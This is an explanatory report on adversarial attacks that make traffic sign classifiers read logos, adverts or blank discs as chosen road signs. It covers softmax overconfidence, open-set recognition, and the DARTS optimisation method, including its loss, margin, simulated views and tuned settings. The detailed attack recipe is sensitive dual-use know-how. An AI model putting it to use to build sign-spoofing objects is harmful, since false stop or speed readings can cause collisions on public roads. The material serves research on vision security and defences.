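# Logos and adverts that traffic sign classifiers read as signs

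## How a car reads traffic signs, and what the attacker wants

A traffic sign recognition system finds and identifies road signs in the pictures from a car's camera. Drivers mostly see its output as a speed limit symbol on the dashboard. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, list speed-limit warning and intelligent speed assistance among the functions that depend on it. The technology is common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence of a windshield camera for sign recognition at thirteen of them.

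Many such systems end in a closed-set classifier, a model that can output only the classes it learned in training. If those classes are all traffic signs, the model labels even a brand logo, an advert or a patch of graffiti as one of them. An attacker can exploit this by slightly altering a logo, or by designing a new image, so that the car identifies it as a sign of the attacker's choice.

### One frame through the pipeline

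*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a study led from Princeton University, introduced the logo attack and tested it on a two-stage pipeline. One program finds regions that may contain a sign, and a separate model classifies the sign. In the road tests, a camera behind the windshield filmed at 2704 by 1520 pixels, and the pipeline processed one frame in five.

A frame goes first to the sign detector, which blurs the picture slightly to suppress noise, keeps only the edges, and searches for circles with the Hough transform. This method counts how many edge points lie on each possible circle and accepts the circles with enough points. A similar routine can find triangles. The detector doesn't check what is printed inside the outline, so a round shop sign can get through as easily as a speed limit sign.

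Next the pipeline crops the region and resizes it to 32 by 32 pixels, the size the classifier accepts. The classifier receives only 1,024 pixels, with three colour values each, from a frame of about four million. The crop removes the pole, the shopfront and the road, and with them most of the clues about whether the object is a sign.

The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a kind of model that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. For the thumbnail $x$ it computes a confidence $P(c \mid x)$ for every class $c$, and the candidate answer is the class with the highest one:

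$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c P(c \mid x)$$

A function called softmax makes the confidences add up to 1 over the known signs, so some sign always has the highest confidence. Finally, the system reports $\hat{y}$ only if $P(\hat{y} \mid x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and otherwise discards the region as a false alarm by the detector.

Once a region has passed the detector, this basic pipeline can reject it as not a sign only by using the confidence threshold $t$. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that this is ordinarily enough. Objects that are not signs usually get low confidence, and their label changes with the background and viewing angle, so a designer can set $t$ close to 1 and ignore objects with unsteady labels. To get past both precautions, an attacker needs an object that the classifier gives the chosen label, with high confidence, in frame after frame as the car approaches.

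Newer systems can still divide the work this way, although the circle finder now looks dated. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (Qureshi, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance system for Pakistani roads. A modern detection network locates signs in the upper half of each frame, and a much smaller network sorts the crops into 35 classes. This split is meant to improve accuracy on cheap hardware, because a single fast network often mislabels small or distant signs, whereas a second model can work on a sharper crop. The detector also assigns each sign one of four broad categories, such as danger or prohibitory, but mistakes there matter little because the design needs only the sign's location from it.

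Mishra and colleagues use a detector that finds candidate signs without assigning them a category. Their system follows each candidate from frame to frame, crops it with a margin, and passes the crop to a classifier with 41 classes. They ran it in a car for 55 minutes over a 26 km route. They note that even without an attacker, commercial advertisements, branded stickers and information placards can trigger the detector and be mislabelled. Their classifier can at least return the label "advertisement", which the Princeton classifier could not.

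### Detectors that find and label in one model

A good deal of research on sign attacks concerns a different kind of system, in which one neural network both finds the signs and labels them. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, presented the first of a family of such detectors, known as YOLO. Their network divides the picture into a grid, 7 by 7 cells in the original version, and for each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, all in a single pass over the full image. The score of a class in a box is a product of three factors:

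$$\Pr(\text{Class}_i \mid \text{Object}) \times \Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IOU}$$

IOU, short for "intersection over union", measures how well the box fits the object. The middle factor, which estimates whether the box holds any object of a known kind, is the one that matters for logos. The classifier in a two-stage pipeline supplies something like the first factor alone, which is the probability of each sign type given that the image shows a sign. YOLO multiplies that by the middle factor, and its training includes many empty cells for which the correct value of that factor is zero. A patch of wall can therefore score close to zero even if it resembles a stop sign more than it resembles any other class.

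*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) kept two steps but put them inside one network. The first module slides over the image features and, at each position, rates nine boxes of different sizes and proportions as "object" or "not object". The second module then labels a few hundred of these boxes, using the same features. In training, boxes that barely overlap any labelled object serve as negative examples, so this design also learns from background.

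Researchers who study these attacks, including Wang and colleagues, call YOLO a one-stage detector and Faster R-CNN a two-stage detector. A two-stage detector is easy to confuse with the two-stage pipeline in the Princeton study, where the two parts are separate and the classifier was never trained on background.

It is hard to establish which design a given car uses, because carmakers keep their systems closed and Wang and colleagues know of no general way to reverse-engineer them. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on attacks with fluorescent ink, describes one-stage and two-stage detectors as the usual choice and vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, as a recent addition. A result on the two-stage pipeline is evidence about that design, but only tests on production cars can show whether it carries over to them.

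### A benchmark that contains only signs

A classifier's possible outputs depend on its training images, and the Princeton classifiers were trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) built it from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. Then they dropped every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. The resulting dataset has 43 classes and 51,839 images (the paper gives 51,840), with 39,209 for training and 12,630 for testing. Some signs are as small as 15 by 15 pixels.

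The best entry in the 2011 competition, a committee of convolutional networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant. The main network that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked reaches 98.50%. When the competition's methods erred, most of them tended to confuse signs of the same group, such as one speed limit with another or one warning triangle with another.

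All these figures measure how well a classifier identifies which of 43 signs a picture shows. Every image contains one traffic sign with a narrow border around it, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute that hosts the data, and an entrant must submit exactly one class for each test image. Entrants cannot answer "none of these", and no image would require that answer. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly without having learned to tell signs from other objects, such as bottle caps.

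A companion collection, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has 900 images of whole road scenes with zero to six signs in each. It tests whether a system can find the signs. With the shape detector in front of it, the Princeton network reached a mean average precision (a measure that combines finding and labelling) of 77.1% on these scenes, which is much less impressive than its score on ready-made crops. Sitawarin and colleagues used the scenes only to evaluate the pipeline, so the classifier was still trained only on signs.

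### Adversarial examples, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed, often only slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. According to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, a person looking at such an image will typically still recognise it for what it was. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a specific wrong answer in advance and succeeds only if the model gives that answer. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success.

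Only a targeted attack makes sense with logos. A classifier that can output only sign classes misclassifies every logo, altered or not. The attacker alters the logo to control which sign the classifier outputs and to raise its confidence in that sign above the threshold.

A logo is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind absent from the training data. A blurred German stop sign is a hard case for a classifier trained on GTSRB, but its training prepared it for images like that and not for logos. Sitawarin and colleagues named their attack after this difference. Most earlier attacks began with an image of the sort the model was trained on and pushed it into a neighbouring class, whereas theirs can begin with any picture, which gives the attacker far more objects to use in an ordinary street.

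An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, and can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the result. A black-box attacker has neither, but sources disagree about whether such an attacker can query the model. NIST allows sending queries and reading the replies, while Sitawarin and colleagues do not. Their black-box attacker relies on transfer, which means that a logo altered using the attacker's own model also works on the target. They train that model on the same dataset as the target, which makes the attack easier than it would be against an unknown car.

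The Princeton group argues that an attacker without white-box access to a car's classifier could buy or rent the car, feed the classifier a suitable set of images, and train a close copy on the outputs. This is conceivable, though the group did not do it. White-box results are best taken as a measure of the worst case, which is also the main reason NIST gives for studying them.

### Altering a sign, hiding a sign, making one appear

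Attacks on sign recognition differ in what stands at the roadside and what the car reports. An attacker can alter a real sign so that the system mistakes it for another, as Sitawarin and colleagues did with a speed limit sign that their classifier read as a different speed limit. An attacker can also hide a real sign from the system, which then reports nothing even though people can still read the sign. Wang and colleagues focused on hiding when they tested production cars because, they argued, it defeats sign recognition entirely.

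An appearing attack makes the system report a sign where there is none. The attacker may use an altered logo or a custom sign, which is a blank disc with a coloured shape or some text on it. To make a custom sign, the attacker optimises the shape or text until the classifier reads the disc as the chosen sign. The rest of this report covers appearing attacks that use such non-sign objects.

A good counterfeit stop sign would also make a car report a stop sign, but it would fool people as well. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, therefore require in their definition that the system report the chosen sign and that people not recognise the object as a traffic sign. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried lenticular prints, ribbed pictures that show one image to the driver and another to a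 camera at a different height. The camera receives a true picture of a sign and the classifier labels it correctly, so these prints are not evidence of how it treats logos.

Ma and colleagues point out that anyone who tampers with a real sign has to work where it stands and leaves damage that a routine inspection can find. A logo that passes for advertising or street art can instead go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, and in their view it breaks no traffic regulation. In their example of the harm, a car on a highway detects a 5 km/h limit, brakes and is hit from behind. A false stop sign in fast traffic could have the same result.

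The effect on a real road would also depend on what the car does with a detected sign. Some cars only display it to the driver, while others act on it. Some also have spatial memory, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. With these cars, fooling the classifier once may be enough for the attacker.

The seriousness of this weakness depends on why a classifier that tells 43 real signs apart almost without error can still classify a logo as a sign. It also depends on whether designers can prevent this, either by training the classifier to reject objects that are not signs or by having the detection stage filter them out first.

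## Why a closed-set classifier labels every shape as some sign

The last layer of a sign classifier produces one number per class, called a score or logit. A score can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the scores $v_1, \dots, v_{43}$ for a thumbnail $x$ into confidences:

$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{43} e^{v_i(x)}}$$

Every numerator is positive, and the denominator is the sum of all 43 numerators, so the confidences add up to exactly 1. If each were below 1/43, their sum would be below 1, so the top class always gets at least 1/43, or about 2.3%, whatever the thumbnail shows. Bendale and Boult (2015) argue in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that the softmax layer causes a good part of the problem, and that the probabilities of the known classes should not have to add up to 1 when the system will also encounter objects of unknown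 classes.

Any sensible threshold would discard a top class with a probability of only 2.3%, but the classifier can also give one class a much higher probability than the others for an unfamiliar object.

### What the confidence measures

An example with three classes shows how this happens.

| Scores | Confidences |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
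| −8, −13, −18 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |

The ratio of any two confidences is $e^{v_i - v_j}$, so the confidences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the confidences unchanged. Multiplying every score by five raises the highest confidence from 0.67 to 0.99, although the classes keep their order. In the last row every score is well below zero, as might happen with a thumbnail that has little in common with any of the signs, and the first class still gets a confidence of 0.99.

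Confidence measures how far one class's score is ahead of the others, so it can be high for an object that resembles no sign. In a classifier with 43 classes, a lead of about 8.3 over each of the other 42 scores is enough for 99% confidence.

Training makes large leads common. It minimises a loss, $-\log P(\text{correct class})$, averaged over the training images. Once the correct class has the highest score, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss further, as multiplying by five did in the table. In *ADS-C* (2026), the median confidence of a well-trained network exceeded 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The same scaling applies when the network processes a picture of something else.

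Softmax outputs reflect uncertainty between known classes. If a blurred thumbnail could be a 30 or an 80, the two classes get similar scores and share the probability. But *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites warnings from other researchers that softmax outputs do not measure how unfamiliar an input is. Bendale and Boult likewise point out that a confidence threshold rejects uncertain predictions, but an object of an unknown class does not necessarily produce one.

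### The part of image space that training leaves free

The loss consists of one term for each training image. Sitawarin and colleagues expanded the benchmark's training set to 86,000 images by randomly changing perspective, brightness and colour, but every image still shows a sign. No term depends on the network's output for a logo, so training never corrects that output, however confident it is.

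The 3,072 colour values of a thumbnail have 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different pictures. Most are meaningless noise, but they also include every logo, hubcap and pizza advert. Training determines how the network scores pictures of signs and similar pictures. For other pictures, the scores are a by-product of weights chosen to classify signs.

A closed-set classifier trained on more varied sign images still labels every shape as some sign. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates changes in how a known class looks from the arrival of a new class, such as a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. Random brightness and perspective only vary the look of known classes, but a logo is like the fox, since none of the available labels is right.

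Training also does little to teach the network what signs have in common. A flat panel with a printed border does not help distinguish the classes if all 43 have one. The loss rewards features that separate the classes, such as a digit, an arrow or a colour, and those features can also appear on objects that are not signs.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) turned this gap into a formal problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They use "classification" for choosing among a given set of classes, and "recognition" for tasks where the system knows only a small part of what it may encounter and must always be able to answer "unknown". Their example is a simple classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat plane. It labels everything on the dog side as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it can easily label a raccoon as a dog.

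They call the region far from all known examples open space, and argue that a system has no good basis there for assigning a label. Suppose $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the system reports a given class and 0 elsewhere. Let $S_O$ be a large ball that contains the training examples of that class as well as the open space $O$. The open space risk is then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

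Open space risk is the fraction of the space labelled as a class that lies far from any example of that class. It is close to 1 for a dog classifier that labels half of the entire space "dog". A closed-set sign classifier without a threshold divides the whole space among its 43 signs, even though nearly all of that space is far from any training example.

The formula cannot give a safety score for a particular classifier. Scheirer and colleagues offer it as one possible definition, and Bendale and Boult point out that it does not specify how to measure distance or in which space.

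Scheirer and colleagues also propose a measure of how open a task is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The German benchmark has 43 training classes, 43 target classes and 43 testing classes, so its openness is 0%. If a car's detector also passed 1,000 other kinds of object to the classifier, the number of testing classes would rise to 1,043 and the openness to 72%. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but it illustrates how much more open a street is than the benchmark.

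### Near-certainty far from the data

A confidence threshold reduces the range of inputs that a classifier accepts as signs, but the accepted inputs can still be far from real signs. Bendale and Boult explain that anything that raises the top score raises the confidence, however far the input is from the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from these units, including a convolutional one, divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

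Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the path $\alpha x$ eventually enters one of them and stays there. From then on the score of class $k$ is

$$v_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (w_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $w_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The differences between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$. This is the multiplication by five from the table, continued without end, so the confidence in one class approaches 1. The result holds for almost every starting point, provided that no two classes have identical weights $w_k$ in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to calm an overconfident network, does not help, because a larger $\alpha$ makes up for it.

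Cameras can't produce such inputs, though, because pixel values stop at full brightness, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore tested random noise, multiplying it by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they forced the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence from each of the four networks they tried.

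Their measurements on ordinary unrelated pictures are more relevant to street scenes. The house-number network is perhaps the most similar to a sign classifier, since it reads digits in small crops of street photographs. It averaged 98.0% confidence on its own test images, 73.2% on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and 72.0% on noise. A confidence threshold that kept 95% of the genuine digits also let through 34.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The overlap was worse for the CIFAR-10 network, where a threshold that kept 95% of its own test images let through 78.3% of the house numbers.

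The problem persists. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, report that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 98% confidence on its own test images and between 77% and 87% on unrelated images and noise. A network for handwritten digits, however, averaged only 11% on noise, barely more than the 10% it would get by treating all ten digits as equally likely. Overconfidence evidently depends on the network and the kind of input. None of these networks classifies traffic signs, so the percentages show a tendency but can't be used to estimate how often overconfidence occurs at the roadside.

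Radial basis function networks, an older design, do not behave this way. Each score is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples. Far from every example these functions approach zero, so the scores become equal and each of 43 signs would get a probability of about 1/43. Hein and colleagues also proved this. A confidence threshold would therefore reliably reject distant inputs, and they called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. They also trained networks to be less confident on noise, which is one of several approaches to rejection.

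### Fooling images

Four years before that theorem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that networks can give near-certain answers to meaningless pictures that are still valid images. They made the pictures with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly picks an image, changes it at random, and keeps the new version if the network gives it a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image received. The algorithm does not check whether people would recognise the picture.

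The algorithm took fewer than 50 rounds to produce unrecognisable images that a network for handwritten digits labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, producing images like television static, the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. When it evolved regular patterns with symmetry and repetition instead, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

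Many of these patterns contain some feature of the class the network assigns them. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the animal's orange and the sea's blue. A motif often repeats across the picture, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence usually fell a little. They concluded that the networks tend to learn local features rather than an object's overall structure. A sign classifier that does the same could respond to a red patch and a white bar on a logo even if they don't form a stop sign.

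The leading explanation in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" is a hypothesis that resembles the argument about open space. A network that learns only to separate classes draws boundaries through the entire image space, and the area it assigns to a class may be far larger than the area its examples occupy. A synthetic image in that area can get a very high confidence if it is far from any boundary. Later work on ReLU networks fits this hypothesis well.

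Images that fooled the network were hardest to produce for ImageNet's cat and dog classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons, which could both be true. The network had seen more pictures of these animals, and the many similar breeds made it difficult to find an image that scored high for one breed and low for all the similar ones, as softmax requires. If the second reason is right, a particular speed limit sign should be harder to imitate than a sign that doesn't resemble any others.

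Fooling images are found by searching for inputs that a classifier labels confidently but wrongly. They prove that such inputs exist, but they can't be used to estimate how often a shop sign or bottle cap happens to be one.

### What unaltered logos and blank discs do

The most direct evidence for sign classifiers comes from Sitawarin and colleagues at Princeton. They made 100 versions of each of seven popular logos, randomly changing only the perspective, brightness and size to imitate different camera views. The classifier gave different labels to different versions of the same logo, and its average confidence was low. It still labelled real signs correctly after the same changes, with confidence very close to 1.

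In a short companion paper, *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the classifier labelled an unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the pipeline discarded it as a false alarm. After the attackers altered the logo, the classifier labelled it "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

Blank discs gave a different result. The group drew three, in orange, white and blue, and the classifier labelled them with high confidence. But the label depended heavily on the disc's orientation and the brightness, so a slight change in camera angle could change it. The group does not explain the high confidence. My guess is that it comes from colour and outline, which a plain round disc shares with many road signs, but the experiment cannot show whether this is right.

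The group argues that ordinary objects are harmless because the classifier gives them unsteady labels with low confidence. The low-confidence part of this argument fails for blank discs, whose labels are unsteady but not low in confidence.

Still, the two precautions complement each other. A confidence threshold close to 1 removes the logo scored at 0.59, and a rule that successive frames must agree removes an object whose label keeps changing. If frames are independent and an object gets its most frequent label in 40% of them, five frames in a row will all show that label about 1% of the time. For an object that gets the same label in 95% of frames, the figure is 77%.

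Real frames are not independent, however, because the view from an approaching car changes gradually. The group drew its 100 versions at random, but on the road a disc might well keep one wrong label for several frames before switching to another. Ten objects, altered on a computer, are also weak evidence for a claim about every round object beside a road. The combination seems to filter out most ordinary objects, though real cars occasionally misread one.

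The threshold is the weaker of the two precautions. Bendale and Boult tested one on 80,000 images, of which 50,000 belonged to the 1,000 classes their network knew, 15,000 showed objects of other classes, and 15,000 were fooling images supplied by Nguyen and colleagues. A network without a threshold gets all 30,000 unknown and fooling images wrong. By their counts, the best threshold increased the total number of correct outcomes by about 6,400. Raising the threshold further makes the system reject more genuine signs, most likely those that are distant or blurred.

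Agreement across frames can improve accuracy as well as security. The system built by Mishra and colleagues stores the last five classifications of each object and picks the most frequent label. Once that label has occurred often enough and its average confidence exceeds a set level, the system locks it, and only strong contrary evidence can change it. This improved accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over classifying each frame separately.

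A blank disc whose label keeps changing would seldom reach the locked state, which helps. But the mechanism is meant to steady the reading of genuine signs, and it can still output a frequent label with low confidence without locking it. It would also help an attacker whose object gets a steady, confident label for a few frames, because the lock would then protect the false label when later frames cast doubt on it.

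An attacker needs the classifier to assign a chosen label with high confidence and to keep assigning it as the view changes. A plain logo usually meets none of these requirements. The classifier already labels a blank disc with high confidence, so the attacker needs to control which label it gets and keep that label stable. The researchers did this by optimising each design over many simulated views at once.

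## How a logo or a blank disc is altered to read as a chosen sign

Sitawarin and colleagues introduced their method in *Rogue Signs* and described it in full in *DARTS*. They expressed the attacker's requirements as a single minimisation problem, which a standard optimiser can work on if the attacker has white-box access.

### From starting image to altered image

The attacker first picks a starting image and a target class. The image can be a drawing or photograph of a logo, an advert, a blank disc or a real sign.

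A program then makes a mask, a grid with a one for every pixel that may change and a zero for every pixel that may not. For a logo, the ones cover the whole logo and the zeros cover the background. The mask stops the optimiser from using part of the permitted change on the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used masks for the same purpose in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), where they altered real stop signs with stickers. They point out that an attacker can't control what is behind a sign, and that the background changes with the viewpoint.

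Next the program shrinks the image and the mask to the classifier's 32 by 32 pixels. At this size the optimiser searches for a change $\delta$, a list of 3,072 numbers, each the amount to raise or lower one colour value. The program then enlarges the change to the size of the original picture and adds it. If that picture measures 640 by 640 pixels, each pixel of the small image corresponds to a block 20 pixels wide. The logo keeps its fine detail, and the change appears over it as coarser patches of colour.

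When a car's pipeline crops the object and shrinks it again, it roughly reverses the enlargement. The result always differs slightly from the thumbnail that the optimiser worked on, because resizing blurs the change a little.

### The minimisation problem

For a thumbnail $x$, the optimiser looks for the change that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x + M \cdot \delta)\big) \;+\; \max\big(\lVert \delta \rVert_p,\; L\big)$$

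| Symbol | Meaning | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | the change to the colour values | found by the optimiser |
| $M$ | the mask of ones and zeros | depends on the picture |
| $\tau_i$ | a random change of view, such as a tilt | new for each copy |
| $B$ | the number of copies, each with its own view | 128 |
| $F$ | the logit loss, low when the target class has the highest score | has a limit $K$ of 100 |
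| $\lVert \delta \rVert_p$ | the size of the change | $p = 1$ |
| $L$ | a floor for the size penalty | 30 |
| $c$ | the weight of the loss against the size penalty | 3 |

The first part of the sum is the average loss over the 128 copies. It is low when the classifier gives the target class a large lead in most of the copies. The second part penalises the size of the change, and the optimiser balances the two.

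With $p = 1$, the size is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 changes. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so changing a thumbnail from all black to all white would be a change of size 3,072. The changes to the logos had an average size of 34.89. If a change of that size were spread evenly, each colour value would shift by about three of the 256 brightness levels. The actual changes are less even, although Sitawarin and colleagues note that in most of their altered images no pixel changes by more than 0.3.

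The floor $L$ is there because very small changes can disappear when somebody prints the picture and a camera films it. While the size of the change is below 30, the second part of the sum stays at 30, so shrinking the change further gains nothing. The optimiser will therefore use the first 30 units if they lower the loss, but the floor doesn't force it to make a large change. Above the floor, with $c = 3$, one more unit of size reduces the sum only if it lowers the average loss by more than a third of a point.

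The altered image $x + \delta$ must also be a valid picture, a condition that the sum does not include. *Rogue Signs* mentions a change of variables, which is a common way to ensure this. The optimiser adjusts numbers that can take any value, and a smooth function turns each into a colour value between 0 and 1.

Adam, a common optimiser, works in small steps. At each step it adds the current change to the thumbnail, makes 128 copies with random views, and runs them all through the classifier. It then computes how slightly adjusting each colour value would alter the average loss, and updates the change to lower it. The group stopped after 3,000 steps, or 384,000 classifications, because further steps hardly lowered the loss. Each picture took about a minute on one data-centre graphics processor.

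Problems of this kind usually have many solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and the optimiser may stop at a poor one. If it fails to make a logo read as the chosen sign, a change that works may still exist.

### The logit loss and its margin

The loss for a single copy compares the score of the target class $T$ with the highest score among the other classes:

$$F(x) = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq T} v_j(x) - v_T(x),\; -K\Big)$$

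Suppose the classifier gives the target, a stop sign, a score of 12 and the highest-scoring rival, a no-entry sign, a score of 4. The difference is 4 − 12 = −8. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be +8, and the optimiser would have to close that gap before the classifier reported a stop sign.

$K$ is the margin, the lead at which the optimiser can stop. With $K = 5$, the loss in the example is −5 instead of −8, because it cannot fall below $-K$. A larger lead in this copy would no longer lower the sum, so the optimiser improves other copies or reduces the size of the change. With $K = 100$, the loss is −8 and raising the lead to 9 would lower it to −9, so the optimiser keeps increasing the lead as long as the gain outweighs the size penalty.

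Softmax turns this lead into confidence. In the worst case, all 42 other classes are tied for second place. The target's confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 42\,e^{-\text{lead}}}$$

A lead of 5 therefore gives a confidence of at least 78%, and a lead of 10 gives at least 99.8%, which is enough to pass all but the strictest confidence thresholds.

A margin far above 10 adds almost nothing to the confidence, but it helps the result survive further disturbance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of such attacks, describes the margin as a minimum degree of robustness. With a margin of zero, the target class may be only just ahead, and a slight disturbance can put another class first. A picture with a lead of 20 can lose 10 points to a shadow or an awkward angle and still get 99.8% confidence.

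This is also a reason to work with scores instead of confidences. The usual training loss, $-\log P(T)$, becomes almost flat once the confidence is high. Its slope with respect to the target's score is $1 - P(T)$ in size, which is only 0.0001 at 99.99% confidence. An optimiser that used this loss would gain little from widening the target's lead further. The logit loss falls by one point for every point of lead until the lead reaches the margin.

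### Simulating the approach of a car

A change that fools the classifier on one thumbnail often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a remedy called expectation over transformations. Instead of maximising the target's confidence for one picture $x'$, the attacker maximises its average over many random views $\tau$ of that picture:

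$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\log P(T \mid \tau(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over all views, $d$ measures how different the altered picture looks from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. There are infinitely many views, so the optimiser estimates the average from a new random sample at each step. Every view must be a differentiable function of the picture so that the optimiser can trace an error in the tilted or darkened copy back to the pixels of the flat picture.

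Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs to make a classifier give each one a label chosen at random. On average, the classifier gave that label to 96.4% of the random views of a picture. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered pattern, which the classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

The average over 128 copies in the Princeton formula is an estimate of the same kind. Sitawarin and colleagues combined three random transformations to imitate what a car's camera does to a roadside object:

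- A perspective transformation moves the four corners of the picture to new positions. It includes rotation and slanting, and it imitates a camera that approaches from one side or from below.
- A brightness adjustment adds the same amount to every colour value and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1, as a rough model of different times of day.
- Resizing imitates different distances, since a far-away object covers fewer pixels in the frame.

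Athalye and colleagues stress that the method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range of transformations, and that a wider range generally requires a larger change. An attacker who wants a logo to fool the classifier at dusk as well as at noon will therefore generally have to alter it more visibly.

Eykholt and colleagues doubted that computed transformations capture all outdoor conditions, so they averaged the loss over photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, together with computed variations. This probably matches real conditions better, but it requires a set of photographs for every object, while the Princeton method needs only one picture, which the attacker can find online.

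Researchers still use simulated views. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), a paper on traffic signs, tilts the sign by up to 35 degrees in each direction and adds motion blur and varied backgrounds. It uses the smallest sign size that the network can still classify to calculate the greatest viewing distance.

### What the tuning test found

Sitawarin and colleagues chose their settings in a test on 22 high-resolution images of real traffic signs, which they altered to read as other signs. They changed one or two settings at a time and kept the rest fixed. They measured how often the classifier gave the target label to the altered images and to ten random simulated views of each, then calculated the share of successes lost in the simulated views.

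| Settings | Success without new views | Success in simulated views | Share of successes lost | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 54.3% | 36.7% | 33% | 37.7 |
| No perspective or brightness changes | 31.9% | 6.3% | 80% | 31.9 |
| Weaker perspective changes | 44.1% | 8.9% | 80% | 33.2 |
| Stronger perspective changes | 51.8% | 44.9% | 13% | 43.7 |
| No brightness changes | 52.6% | 34.6% | 34% | 36.6 |
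| Margin $K$ of 50 | 48.2% | 28.6% | 41% | 32.9 |
| Margin $K$ of 200 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 15% | 50.5 |
| 512 copies instead of 128 | 46.4% | 37.8% | 19% | 35.8 |

Without perspective and brightness changes during optimisation, the attack lost 80% of its successes in simulated views, compared with 33% under the chosen settings. Nearly all of the difference comes from perspective, because leaving out only the brightness changes had almost no effect and weakening the perspective changes was almost as harmful as leaving out both.

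Simulated views also raised the success rate on the altered picture itself, from 31.9% to 54.3%. The resizing may explain this, since even a picture seen straight on is enlarged and then shrunk before it reaches the classifier. A change that still works when the picture is tilted probably also works after resizing.

Raising the margin from 100 to 200 made the attack more robust and the change to the image larger. Under the formula, this can happen only if the target's lead already exceeded 100 in some copies. This network's scores must therefore span a much wider range than those in the worked example, so a margin of 100 is less extreme than it looks.

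Most gains in robustness came with a larger change, but using 512 copies reduced the losses without one, at about four times the computation. By contrast, *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which describes an attack with patches along the edges of signs, uses only four random views per step to save time.

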